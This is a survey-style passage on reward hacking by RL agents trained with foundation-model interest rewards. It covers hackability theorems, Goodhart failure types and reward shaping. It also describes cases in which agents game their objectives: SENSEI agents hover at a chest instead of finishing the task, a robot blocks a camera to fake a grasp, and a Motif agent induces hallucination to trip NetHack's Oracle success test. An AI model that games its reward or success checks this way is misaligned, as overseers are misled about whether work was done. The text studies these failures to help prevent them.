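More pictures wouldn't help, because D also holds the block over the open drawer for a moment, and the judge rates that moment correctly. E is also easy to find, since it amounts to D stopped halfway. A penalty for repetition, such as Motif's message count, could remove most of E's advantage, but it would change the reward, not the judge.

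### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise definition of this kind of conflict. Let $J_{\text{int}}(\pi)$ be the total interest reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average, with later rewards discounted, and let $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ be the same total for the task reward. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

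$$J_{\text{int}}(\pi')>J_{\text{int}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi')<J_{\text{task}}(\pi).$$

The rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the task return, as the change from D to E does. If no pair of policies in the set meets this condition, the rewards are unhackable. The definition compares only rankings, which suits interest rewards because their scale is arbitrary. The proxy gap is harder to apply because subtracting one reward from another means little until both are on the same scale.

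The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. The pair is unhackable if the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, provided that each policy is certain either to clean a given room or not to.

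That safety disappears once policies can be stochastic, which means they can choose actions by chance. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. On average, it earns 0.4 from the proxy and is worth 1.4 to the owner. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the real value by 0.9.

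Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return from it. If the proxy and the task reward are both non-trivial, the proxy is therefore hackable whenever it ranks any two policies differently from the task reward.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

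$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward therefore has one direction in which a change in these visit counts raises the return fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other. Stochastic policies can adjust their probabilities by tiny amounts in any direction, so some policy can make that change.

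The result also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite set of policies and a given task reward, there is always some non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The existence of such a proxy doesn't show that a network fitted to GPT-4's answers is one.

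A designer may need to compare only two policies, the one already in use and the newly trained one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable relative to a set containing only a reference policy and the optimised policy. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering all policies, but it may be enough to decide whether to switch.

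Forecasting errors have a similar theorem. An agent that practises on imagined events can favour a policy that does well only in its imagination. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over all stochastic policies, a world model and the real environment will disagree about which of two policies is better, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper also works out when the disagreement must be small. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then the model and reality can't rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$, as long as the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

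$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a model error of 1% and a margin of one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps, while the agent's effective horizon at $\gamma=0.99$ is 100 steps. But the theorem assumes a fixed model, and SENSEI's agent keeps correcting its model as it explores.

### What training actually reaches

The theorem about rewards shows that a bad change of policy exists, but not that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts conflicts that hardly matter in practice. A policy with little proxy reward and enormous real value makes a pair of rewards hackable, but an agent maximising the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't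 solve climate change.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. But Motif's reward also depends on how often a message has appeared, and SENSEI's uncertainty reward changes as the agent learns. So the theorem describes the interest reward in a simplified world better than it describes either complete system.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks, with random pairs of task and proxy rewards, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. The task return dropped after an earlier peak in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. This figure doesn't estimate the rate for interest rewards, because neither the environments nor the rewards resemble those of SENSEI or Motif, but it does show that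 hackable pairs often cause no such drop.

Their explanation is geometric. If the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, increasing the proxy return almost always increases the task return at first. Eventually the agent reaches the limit of what any policy can do in that direction and has to move along the boundary, where more proxy reward can mean less task reward. A designer who sees both returns rise early in training therefore can't be confident that the task return will keep rising.

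Results with language models are less comforting. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds, where the reward visible to the agent differed from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training raised the visible reward, but the hidden measure didn't improve and sometimes fell. The researchers attribute this to the models' initial competence, which lets the models quickly find something that earns reward and settle on it before trying the safer alternative. An agent in the drawer example could similarly settle on E before it learned to shut the drawer.

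### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with a goal. Each fits one of the errors above fairly well, although real failures often combine several of them.

Regressional failure corresponds to random errors in judging, which tend to inflate the highest scores. Suppose a score is the sum of true interest and noise, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. A state that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points more interesting than the average state. Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign kind of failure, because the option with the highest score still has the highest expected true value.

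El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large errors are in the proxy. A judge that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore be safer than one that is nearly always right but occasionally wildly wrong.

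Extremal failure occurs when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the measure worked, and it corresponds to fitting errors. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example that taller people tend to play basketball better, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this failure to extrapolation rather than interpolation, and notes that the change can be abrupt and so hard to foresee. A reward network trained without any stacks of blocks is extrapolating when it rates one, and new answers about stacks could correct its error. Forecasting errors can also cause extremal failure when the agent imagines events far from its experience.

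The relevance gap leads to causal failure, in which the agent's intervention removes the reason the measure and the goal were correlated. Among policies A to D, holding the block over the drawer correlates with success because policies that get that far usually let go and shut the drawer. Policy E reaches the same interesting moment without completing these steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher will lead to longer answers that are no better.

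Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the "cobra effect" as an example, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. An agent trained on an interest reward resembles the breeders, since it exploits an incentive the designer gave it. The agent could cause judging errors if its behaviour affects what the judge sees. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the model that set its reward by placing itself between the camera and an object it was meant to grasp. GPT-4 gives its answers before SENSEI's agent is introduced, so the agent can't influence them, but it could still present misleading images to the fitted network.

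This last match is the loosest. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it is defined by agents while the others are mostly defined by statistics. The robot at the camera illustrates the problem. One could equally call its behaviour a causal failure, because it produced the appearance of a grasp without actually grasping, and that description doesn't require assuming that it intended to deceive.

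### Exploration aid or final objective

A defender of interest rewards can object that they were never meant to equal the task. They are meant to get the agent to the drawer, and another reward can teach it what to do there. On this view, it is unfair to criticise policy E for leaving the drawer open.

The objection holds when the reward is used only to guide exploration. In SENSEI's MiniHack tests, a new policy learned the task after the exploration, so the exploring policy never had to perform it. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest treating learned rewards in general as aids to learning a policy, and validating that policy before using it.

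When the reward is used only to gather experience, low task success during exploration isn't harmful in itself. Policy E could be quite useful, because it teaches the agent to pick up the block and bring it to the drawer. The divergence does harm if the experience lacks something later training needs, so that the agent learns the task more slowly or less well than it would have without the interest reward. For example, E provides no experience of shutting the drawer. Similarly, an agent that stays beside a chest without opening it collects little information about opening chests.

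An exploration reward can fail this test. In MiniHack, world models from SENSEI's exploration led to faster learning than training from scratch, but those from Plan2Explore, which used only the uncertainty reward, did not consistently speed up learning. A fair comparison should also count the 500,000 steps of exploration, unless the designer can reuse that exploration for many later tasks.

Task success matters directly when the interest reward helps determine the policy that the designer will use. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a workable definition of harm for this case. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

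In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars join simulated traffic. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But when the researchers optimised average speed alone, the cars learned to block the slip road, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

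Whether a change of policy counts as hacking depends on the base policy. If the drawer robot already follows D, switching to E counts, because success falls from 90% to 0%. Switching from A to E doesn't count, because both policies always fail. For an interest reward, a more informative baseline is often the same agent trained for equally long on the task reward alone. If that agent would have reached D, the interest reward did harm, whichever policy the robot started with. If it would have stayed at A, the interest reward hasn't harmed task success, but it hasn't improved it yet either.

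An interest reward that is added to the task reward remains part of the final objective if the designer never reduces its weight, even if the designer thinks of it as an exploration aid. If no task training follows the exploration, the exploring policy is the final policy, so its failures at the task are failures of the finished system.

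## Agents that stay at interesting states and leave the task undone

Policy E, the robot that holds a block over an open drawer until time runs out, was an invented example, but Sancaktar and colleagues found something similar in a working system. To test how much SENSEI depends on its uncertainty reward, they removed that reward and let the agent explore using only the interest reward.

### The unopened chest

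One test environment was KeyChest, a MiniHack dungeon the researchers designed. The agent starts in a corridor with several rooms leading off it. One room contains a key and another a chest, and their positions change with each attempt, or episode. The agent can step in four directions, and a fifth action opens the chest if the agent is next to it and has the key. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it. The episode ends when the chest opens or after 800 steps. Opening the chest earns a task reward of 1, which the researchers recorded but withheld from the agent.

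Each agent explored for 500,000 steps, and the researchers ran each method ten times. In their example episode, the interest reward jumps just before the agent picks up the key and climbs further when it reaches the chest with the key, so the reward seems to follow progress on the task well. The agent without an uncertainty reward often picked up the key and went to the chest, but then it hovered there and collected substantially less task reward than the full version of SENSEI.

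According to the researchers, the agent has no real incentive to open the chest, because being at the chest with the key is already interesting and opening it ends the episode. A version of KeyChest in which play continues after the chest opens would test this explanation directly.

The second dungeon, KeyRoom, has a key in a large room of 15 by 15 squares and a locked door to a smaller room with a staircase. To complete the task, the agent must reach the staircase within 600 steps, and it sees only two squares in each direction. Without the uncertainty reward, it often picked up the key but didn't explore enough afterwards to find the door and leave.

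This looks like a different failure, because the agent missed a better option under its own reward. Opening the door doesn't end the episode, and the interest reward is higher at the door with the key than elsewhere, so the agent would have earned more by going there. Having the key may be part of the reason it didn't. The researchers told GPT-4 what each agent was carrying and that collecting items was crucial, so the fitted reward is probably high for almost any view once the agent has the key. A better learning algorithm might solve this part of KeyRoom, but in KeyChest it would only make the agent hover more reliably.

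### Why hovering pays

Suppose the interest reward is 1 at each step the agent spends at the chest with the key. The discount factor is 0.99 and 400 steps remain. If the agent stays, it collects

$$\sum_{t=0}^{399}0.99^t=\frac{1-0.99^{400}}{1-0.99}\approx 98.2.$$

If the agent opens the chest, the episode ends and it collects a reward of at most 1 for that step, whereas staying earns about 98 times as much.

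The agent could hover for 399 steps and open the chest on the last one without losing any interest reward, but it wouldn't gain any either, so that reward gives it no incentive to open the chest. Its observations also don't include a clock.

More generally, if hovering pays $h$ per step, opening pays $g$ once, and $n$ steps remain, opening is better only when

$$g>h\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

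Even if the judge rated an open chest ten times as interesting as a closed one ($g=10$ and $h=1$), hovering would still yield more reward whenever at least 11 steps remain.

This arithmetic assumes only that the judge rates a picture of an agent at a chest with the right key as more interesting than a picture of an empty corridor, and most people would agree with that rating. A judge that matched human opinion on every pair of pictures would therefore produce the same behaviour, as long as the agent added up the ratings and the chest ended the episode. Sancaktar and colleagues used their hand-built oracle only in Robodesk, so they didn't test a faultless judge in KeyChest. Still, a newer and more accurate model than GPT-4 probably wouldn't change the behaviour there.

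The reward function depends only on the current view and whether the agent has the key. The four-hundredth view of the chest looks like the first, so it gets the same rating. A person would be bored by the chest long before step 400, so an accurate model of human interest would stop rewarding it. To capture boredom, designers would need the judge to rate sequences rather than single moments. The researchers suggest using videos in future work, mainly to convey events that a single picture misses. A judge that compared whole episodes might well prefer the one in which the chest opens.

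The hovering also depends on where zero falls on the rating scale, which GPT-4's answers don't determine. The preference loss fixes only the differences between ratings, so a designer could subtract 1.5 from all of them and fit those answers equally well. The agent would then lose 0.5 per step by hovering, or about 49 over the remaining 400 steps, but only 0.5 in total by opening the chest, so it would open the chest immediately. This is a weak remedy, because an agent that loses reward at every step gains by ending the episode in any way it can, which in a more dangerous dungeon could include getting killed.

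Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way* of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers, many of which satisfied the wording of an objective but not its purpose. They argue that foundation models haven't removed this problem and can make it worse. Anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, but KeyChest fits the pattern.

### Staying with the nearest objects

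In Robodesk, the agent without an uncertainty reward mostly handled the buttons, the drawer and the flat block. It largely ignored the sliding cabinet, the upright block and the ball, which are farther from where the arm starts. The researchers ran this test three times, with a million exploration steps each. They suggest that the agent had no incentive to look further once it had found high interestingness rewards nearby.

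This explanation does not depend on the end of the episode. Suppose that handling the drawer gives a reward of 1 per step, that the ball is 20 steps away, and that the agent receives no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying with the drawer for a full episode of 250 steps gives a return of about 92. If the ball also gives 1 per step, going there gives a return of about 74. The ball would have to be rated about 25% more interesting than the drawer for the trip to increase the return. A perfectly accurate judge might rate the two equally, in which case the agent would maximise its return by never going to the ball.

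This is a poor result for an agent meant to explore, though not necessarily for a designer who only needs the drawer. With a large fixed weight on interest, the agent narrowed to the same three kinds of object, and its results fluctuated more. Because the pattern appeared in both tests, it is more believable than it would be from three runs alone.

A fixed weight is also hard to choose because the interest reward has no natural scale. If a different fit produced ratings twice as large, the same weight would give the interest reward twice as much influence.

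### Uncertainty and visit counts

The uncertainty reward gives the agent a reason to try something new at the chest, but it fades as the agent's predictive models come to agree about whatever it has done many times. In KeyChest, when SENSEI's agent is above the interest threshold, it earns a quarter of the interest reward plus the full uncertainty reward. Once the uncertainty has faded, hovering at the chest is worth $0.25\times 98.2$, or about 25. Opening the chest is worth 0.25 plus the uncertainty reward from that one action, which would have to exceed 24 for opening to be better.

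Yet the full version of SENSEI did open the chest more often, probably because the agent relies on its world model's predictions, and a model that has seen few openings can't reliably predict that opening ends the episode. Until it can, opening appears to offer something new without any loss of future reward, so even a small uncertainty reward is enough to make the agent open the chest. If so, the remedy is partly temporary, because the agent's incentive to open the chest weakens as it learns what happens. This may be enough for exploration, but it is a weak basis for a finished policy.

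Another remedy is to divide the interest reward by the number of visits, so that the second step at the chest pays a half, the third a third, and so on. Without discounting, 400 steps at the chest were worth 400. They are now worth

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{400}\approx 6.6.$$

With the discount factor of 0.99, the total falls sharply to about 4.6. The chest's reward is down to 0.25 by the agent's fourth visit, so the agent gets a higher reward for going to an unvisited corner that the judge rates at 0.3.

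But this only reduces the reward for staying at the chest, and the agent still has no reason to open it. Even 4.6 is more than the 1 it could earn by opening the chest at once. Motif's steeper formula, which divides by the cube of the count, lowers the total for staying to about 1.2, still slightly more than 1. Once the reward at the chest has shrunk, the agent can also leave and collect interestingness rewards elsewhere. As long as every further step gives a reward above zero, ending the episode always gives up some reward. Dividing by a count never turns that loss into a gain. It does make the loss smaller, so an agent that sometimes acts at random loses less when it opens the chest by accident.

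### Paying only for changes in interest

The problem of agents repeatedly collecting a helpful bonus is much older than foundation models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning, describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

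Klassen explains this with a small example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that keeps repeating this trip eventually collects more reward than one that goes to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the trip gives a total of −2 and the problem disappears.

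Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, adds the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

To apply this to KeyChest, let the potential be the judge's interest rating. The agent then earns reward when it moves somewhere more interesting and loses reward when it leaves. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

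$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does.

With the same numbers as before, the potential at the chest is 1. If the agent opens the chest, the potential drops to 0 and it earns $-1$. If it stays at the chest, each step earns $0.99\times 1-1$, or $-0.01$, until the episode ends and the potential drops to 0. These small losses add up to about $-0.98$, and the final drop contributes another $-0.02$ after discounting. The total is $-1$, the same as for opening the chest, whereas staying was previously worth 98 times as much as opening.

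That exact tie is also the limitation, because SENSEI's agent explores without a task reward that could break it. Ng and colleagues prove that adding such a shaping reward leaves the best policies for the original task unchanged. If opening the chest also gives a task reward of 1, opening it at once is worth 0 and hovering is worth $-1$, so the agent should open it. Klassen notes in slides that the shaping reward lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, the potential of that state, so policies that were all worth 0 to begin with remain tied. The agent might still chase rising interest early in training, before it has learned that the reward will later be subtracted, but a fully trained agent would have no objective.

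The potential at the end of the episode also matters. If the designer sets it to 0 when the chest opens but leaves it at 1 when time runs out, hovering is worth $0.99^{400}-1$, or about $-0.98$, and opening is worth $-1$, so hovering is again slightly better. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives a more general condition on the final potential that rules out this kind of mistake, as long as each intrinsic reward doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

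Most intrinsic rewards don't have the form the theorem requires, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, so they may change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert an arbitrary intrinsic reward into a suitable form. The agent collects the reward as usual, and the conversion subtracts the accumulated total on the last step of the episode. An agent that has converged to an optimal policy can't exploit the converted reward.

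This guarantee may be hard to use in a long episode. A reward on the last of 400 steps is discounted to less than 2% of its original value, so cancelling the hovering agent's total of 98.2 would take a final penalty of about 5,400. An agent could easily learn from the steady rewards for a long time before it learned to expect the penalty. The paper on action-dependent shaping also describes a normalised version that uses an estimate of the average intrinsic reward, which should reduce the final penalty.

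The practical benefits of potentials also vary. Ng and colleagues reported large reductions in learning time, and Klassen's slides show that their tests used small grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in speed on a humanoid robot, but the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale. That would be useful for an interest reward, whose scale is arbitrary. When there is a task reward, doubling an ordinary interest reward can make a useful agent stay at interesting states and leave the task undone, while doubling every potential doesn't change the best policy.

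### When exploration is only the first stage

The defence that exploration is only a first stage depends on how well a later policy learns the task. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in both dungeons. They used the world models from 500,000 steps of exploration to start DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy inside a world model, and this time gave the agent the task reward. They compared the results with DreamerV3 started from a Plan2Explore world model or from scratch, and with PPO, a widely used method without a world model. Each comparison used ten runs.

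The agents that started from SENSEI's world models learned the tasks in KeyRoom and KeyChest fastest. In KeyRoom, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently, and the researchers estimate SENSEI's advantage at about a hundredfold. In KeyChest, PPO had its first successes early but took longer on average to become reliable.

The hundredfold figure leaves out the exploration steps. Taken literally, it implies about 200,000 steps of task training. SENSEI also needed 500,000 steps of exploration, after Plan2Explore had used another 500,000 to collect pictures for GPT-4 to judge. Including these brings the total to 1.2 million steps and reduces the advantage to about seventeenfold, which is still large.

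The comparison with Plan2Explore is the most informative, because both methods explored for equally long before the same algorithm learned the task. The main difference was the reward during exploration, although SENSEI also benefited from the earlier pictures and ran at about three-quarters of Plan2Explore's speed on the same kind of processor. SENSEI's faster learning is therefore good evidence that an interest reward can improve exploration when combined with an uncertainty reward.

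The researchers built these world models with the full version of SENSEI and didn't test later learning with the interest-only agent's model, so the result isn't evidence in favour of the hovering agent. They suggest that SENSEI's model was useful because its agent had spent more time on relevant events, such as opening the chest, which the hovering agent did too rarely.

Even so, the hovering agent's experience might be very useful. Its world model would capture how to find the key and the chest, and a new policy at the chest would have only five actions to try. A random choice there would open it one time in five, although the other four actions could move the agent away first. The KeyRoom agent's experience would probably be less useful, because a policy trained on it would still have to find the door. An agent that fails the task for a long time can still collect most of the experience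 another agent needs to learn it, depending on where it got stuck.

The defence is weaker if the exploration reward remains in place while the agent learns the task. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) tries to keep the two roles separate within a single stage of training. In its system, VLMeg, an exploration term rewards the agent for following a generated example of the task, and a vision-language model separately checks whether the agent completed it. The reward at each step is

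$$r_t=r_{\text{expl},t}+\lambda R_{\text{succ}},$$

where $R_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success in the whole episode and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The exploration term is there only to guide the agent towards situations worth checking for success. But it remains in the sum, so it stays a guide only if $\lambda$ is large enough for success to outweigh whatever the agent could earn by lingering along the way.

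## Combining an interest reward with a task reward

When designers add an interest reward to a task reward, the agent may linger at interesting states if success is worth too little. In most of their NetHack experiments with Motif, Klissarov and colleagues made success worth a great deal. They multiplied the interest reward by 0.1. In tasks with a rare reward, success gave a task reward of 50, which they multiplied by 10, so each success added 500 to the total. A message rated two standard deviations above average added 0.2 the first time it appeared. Lingering was a poor option because the agent would need 2,500 of those to match one success. In one task, the agent still learned to fool the test for success, which the researchers hadn't intended.

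That task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. This game character is unrelated to the hand-built oracle in the SENSEI experiments.

### A higher score without a reward for scoring

The main NetHack task is to maximise the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches new levels. Klissarov and colleagues compared agents trained on the score alone, on the interest reward alone and on the sum of the two, with ten runs of each. The agent trained only on the interest reward scored higher than the agent trained only on the score, and the agent trained on the sum scored higher still. Agents trained with random network distillation or either of two other novelty rewards did not score significantly higher than the agent trained on the score alone.

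The agents' behaviour suggests why. The agent trained on the score hurried down to new levels, because reaching them raises the score, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the interest reward was more cautious, killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner.

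The judge's preference for promising events, such as a door opening, may also have helped. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes later work in which rewards of this kind correlated strongly with the value functions agents had learned by the end of training. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state. If the interest reward resembles one from the start, the agent has less to learn from the points alone.

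The default prompt told the judge to prefer agents that maximise the score, which makes the result less surprising. A prompt without that instruction also led to good scores, but including it raised them considerably. The messages also came from agents trained on the score, so the researchers tested whether the judge needed examples of skilled play. They discarded every pair that included a moment from an episode scoring above 700, which left about 100,000 of the 500,000 pairs, and results barely fell. Results collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained.

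In one respect, the interest reward matched what people want better than the score did. Each player starts with a pet. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the player could have killed for points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time. The agent trained on the interest reward did so 33.4% of the time, though this figure varied widely between runs. The score is also a proxy. Facebook AI's *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes all seven of the environment's benchmark tasks as "only proxy tasks".

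When the researchers stopped dividing Motif's interest reward by the number of times a message had appeared, the agent fell into endless loops of seeking out armour and weapons. The judge rated these items highly, and a human player would be right to want them, but the score task gave the agent no action to use them. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* argues more broadly that the environment's limits on what agents can observe and do put much of the game's complexity out of reach.

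### Rare rewards and the size of the judge

Three other tasks rewarded the agent only when it reached the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. For the second level, Motif learned faster than random network distillation but ended with a lower success rate. For the third and fourth, agents trained on the task reward alone, or with random network distillation added, never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress with the interest reward alone and more with both rewards.

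Klissarov and colleagues also varied the judge on the third-level task, using versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and found that larger judges led to higher success rates. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif's published code with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between them on the score or Oracle tasks. They tested five runs of each and didn't repeat the third-level comparison. A plausible explanation is that a small newer model has already learned enough to rate short messages from the early game.

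A reward much simpler than one from a language model may be enough for these tasks. Zheng and colleagues tried a reward that turns the words of each message into numbers, adds them up and measures how close the total is to the total for a sentence describing the goal. When they divided this reward by message count, as Motif does, it performed nearly as well as Motif. Without the division, it never succeeded in any of the three tasks they checked. Some of Motif's success may therefore come from rewarding varied messages on roughly the right topics, which takes little judgement.

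The crude reward failed when the wording of the goal mattered. Zheng and colleagues tested it with two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold, and the agents behaved almost identically. With the same goals, a reward based on a language model's labels produced two clearly different agents.

### The hallucinated Oracle

According to Facebook AI, the Oracle appears four to nine levels into the dungeon. Agents trained on only the task reward or only the interest reward never found it. Agents trained on both found it about 30% of the time, though Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

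When the researchers looked at how the agent was succeeding, they found that it almost never went past the first level. Instead, it stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random other creatures, so the agent stood beside a monster, without attacking, until the monster looked like the Oracle. The environment then marked the task complete.

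It did so because its test for success only checks whether the symbol for the Oracle is next to the symbol for the agent (D'Oro, 2023, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*). D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, calls the behaviour wireheading because the agent tampered with its own senses to obtain the reward.

In the discussion under D'Oro's post, a NetHack player doubted the story. The game has about 385 types of monster, so the agent would need about 137 turns next to a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would rarely survive that long. One of the lead authors looked again and found that the agent was repeatedly pressing Enter. This changes what the player hallucinates without letting game time pass, so the monster can't attack. If each press picks one of 385 creatures at random, about 267 presses give a 50% chance of seeing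 the Oracle.

The agent found this strategy by trial and error. The language model's only role was to compare pairs of messages before the agent's training began.

Klissarov and colleagues call the general phenomenon "misalignment by composition". In their account, an agent that optimises either reward separately pursues what its designers intend, but an agent that optimises the sum of the two pursues something else.

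### What each reward contributed

The trick was worthwhile because the success test awarded the same 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle as for the real one, with or without an interest reward. The test and the designers' intended task were already a hackable pair, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, before anyone added Motif.

The agent trained only on the task reward didn't use the trick because it never earned any reward and so learned nothing. It would be odd to count this in the task reward's favour. D'Oro partly concedes this, describing the behaviour each reward produces on its own as "either an incompetent or a competent one".

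The interest reward made the agent competent enough to survive the long time it takes for a yellow mold to turn up, and then to win the fight. Motif may also have pushed the agent towards the trick more directly. The messages it rated most highly include two prompts to eat a corpse on the floor, one for a sewer rat and one for a partly eaten rothe. These prompts appear when the player gives the command to eat while standing over a corpse. The agent was therefore earning interest reward for starting to eat the corpses it found, and because Motif counts each wording separately, the prompt for a new kind of corpse would earn the full reward.

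Klissarov and colleagues don't draw this connection, and it may be unimportant. One could check by retraining the agent without the reward for those messages. They had also changed the game so that one key made the agent eat a random item it was carrying, since the original eating command didn't work for most carried items. They don't report whether the trick depended on this change.

Improving the interest reward can make the outcome worse when the task reward has a loophole. With the default prompt, the agent succeeded on the Oracle task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter judge than with the two smaller ones. The researchers present this as better performance, but nearly all the success they observed with that prompt and judge came from hallucination, so the larger judge probably made the agent better at cheating.

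### A corrected task and a reworded prompt

The researchers then closed the loophole with a corrected task, oracle-sober, in which the agent must stand beside the Oracle while not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards could still do this, though less often than before, and an agent trained on the interest reward alone did slightly better than the other methods. So Motif could help the agent with the real task once the trick no longer worked. The correction removes only the exploit that the researchers knew about.

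They also kept the faulty test and reworded the judge's prompt, leaving its meaning almost the same. The new prompt calls the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asks the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asks which message shows improvement with respect to the goal rather than progress towards it. An agent trained with the resulting interest reward went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle.

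Klissarov and colleagues explain that the new wording changes the judge's preferences, which changes the fitted reward and therefore what the agent learns. They don't identify which preferences mattered. On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference, perhaps because there are many ways to score points and few ways to satisfy the Oracle test. D'Oro concludes that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system of this kind will be aligned. The experiment compares only two prompts, so it can't show how often a seemingly harmless rewording would matter.

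Deliberate changes to the prompt had more predictable results. The researchers wrote three prompts, one each favouring gold, combat and going downstairs. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, these led to 106% more gold, 150% more kills and 17% more descents, respectively. But the combat prompt had the side effect of raising the rating of a message asking whether the player really wants to attack the little dog. Under the default prompt, harming the pet had been among the lowest-rated events.

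### Two harmless rewards or one faulty one

Either closing the loophole or rewording the prompt was enough to stop the hallucination trick, so the observed behaviour depended on both the faulty test and the particular interest reward. The case can be read as an ordinary bug in the task reward or as an example of rewards that are harmless separately but misleading in combination.

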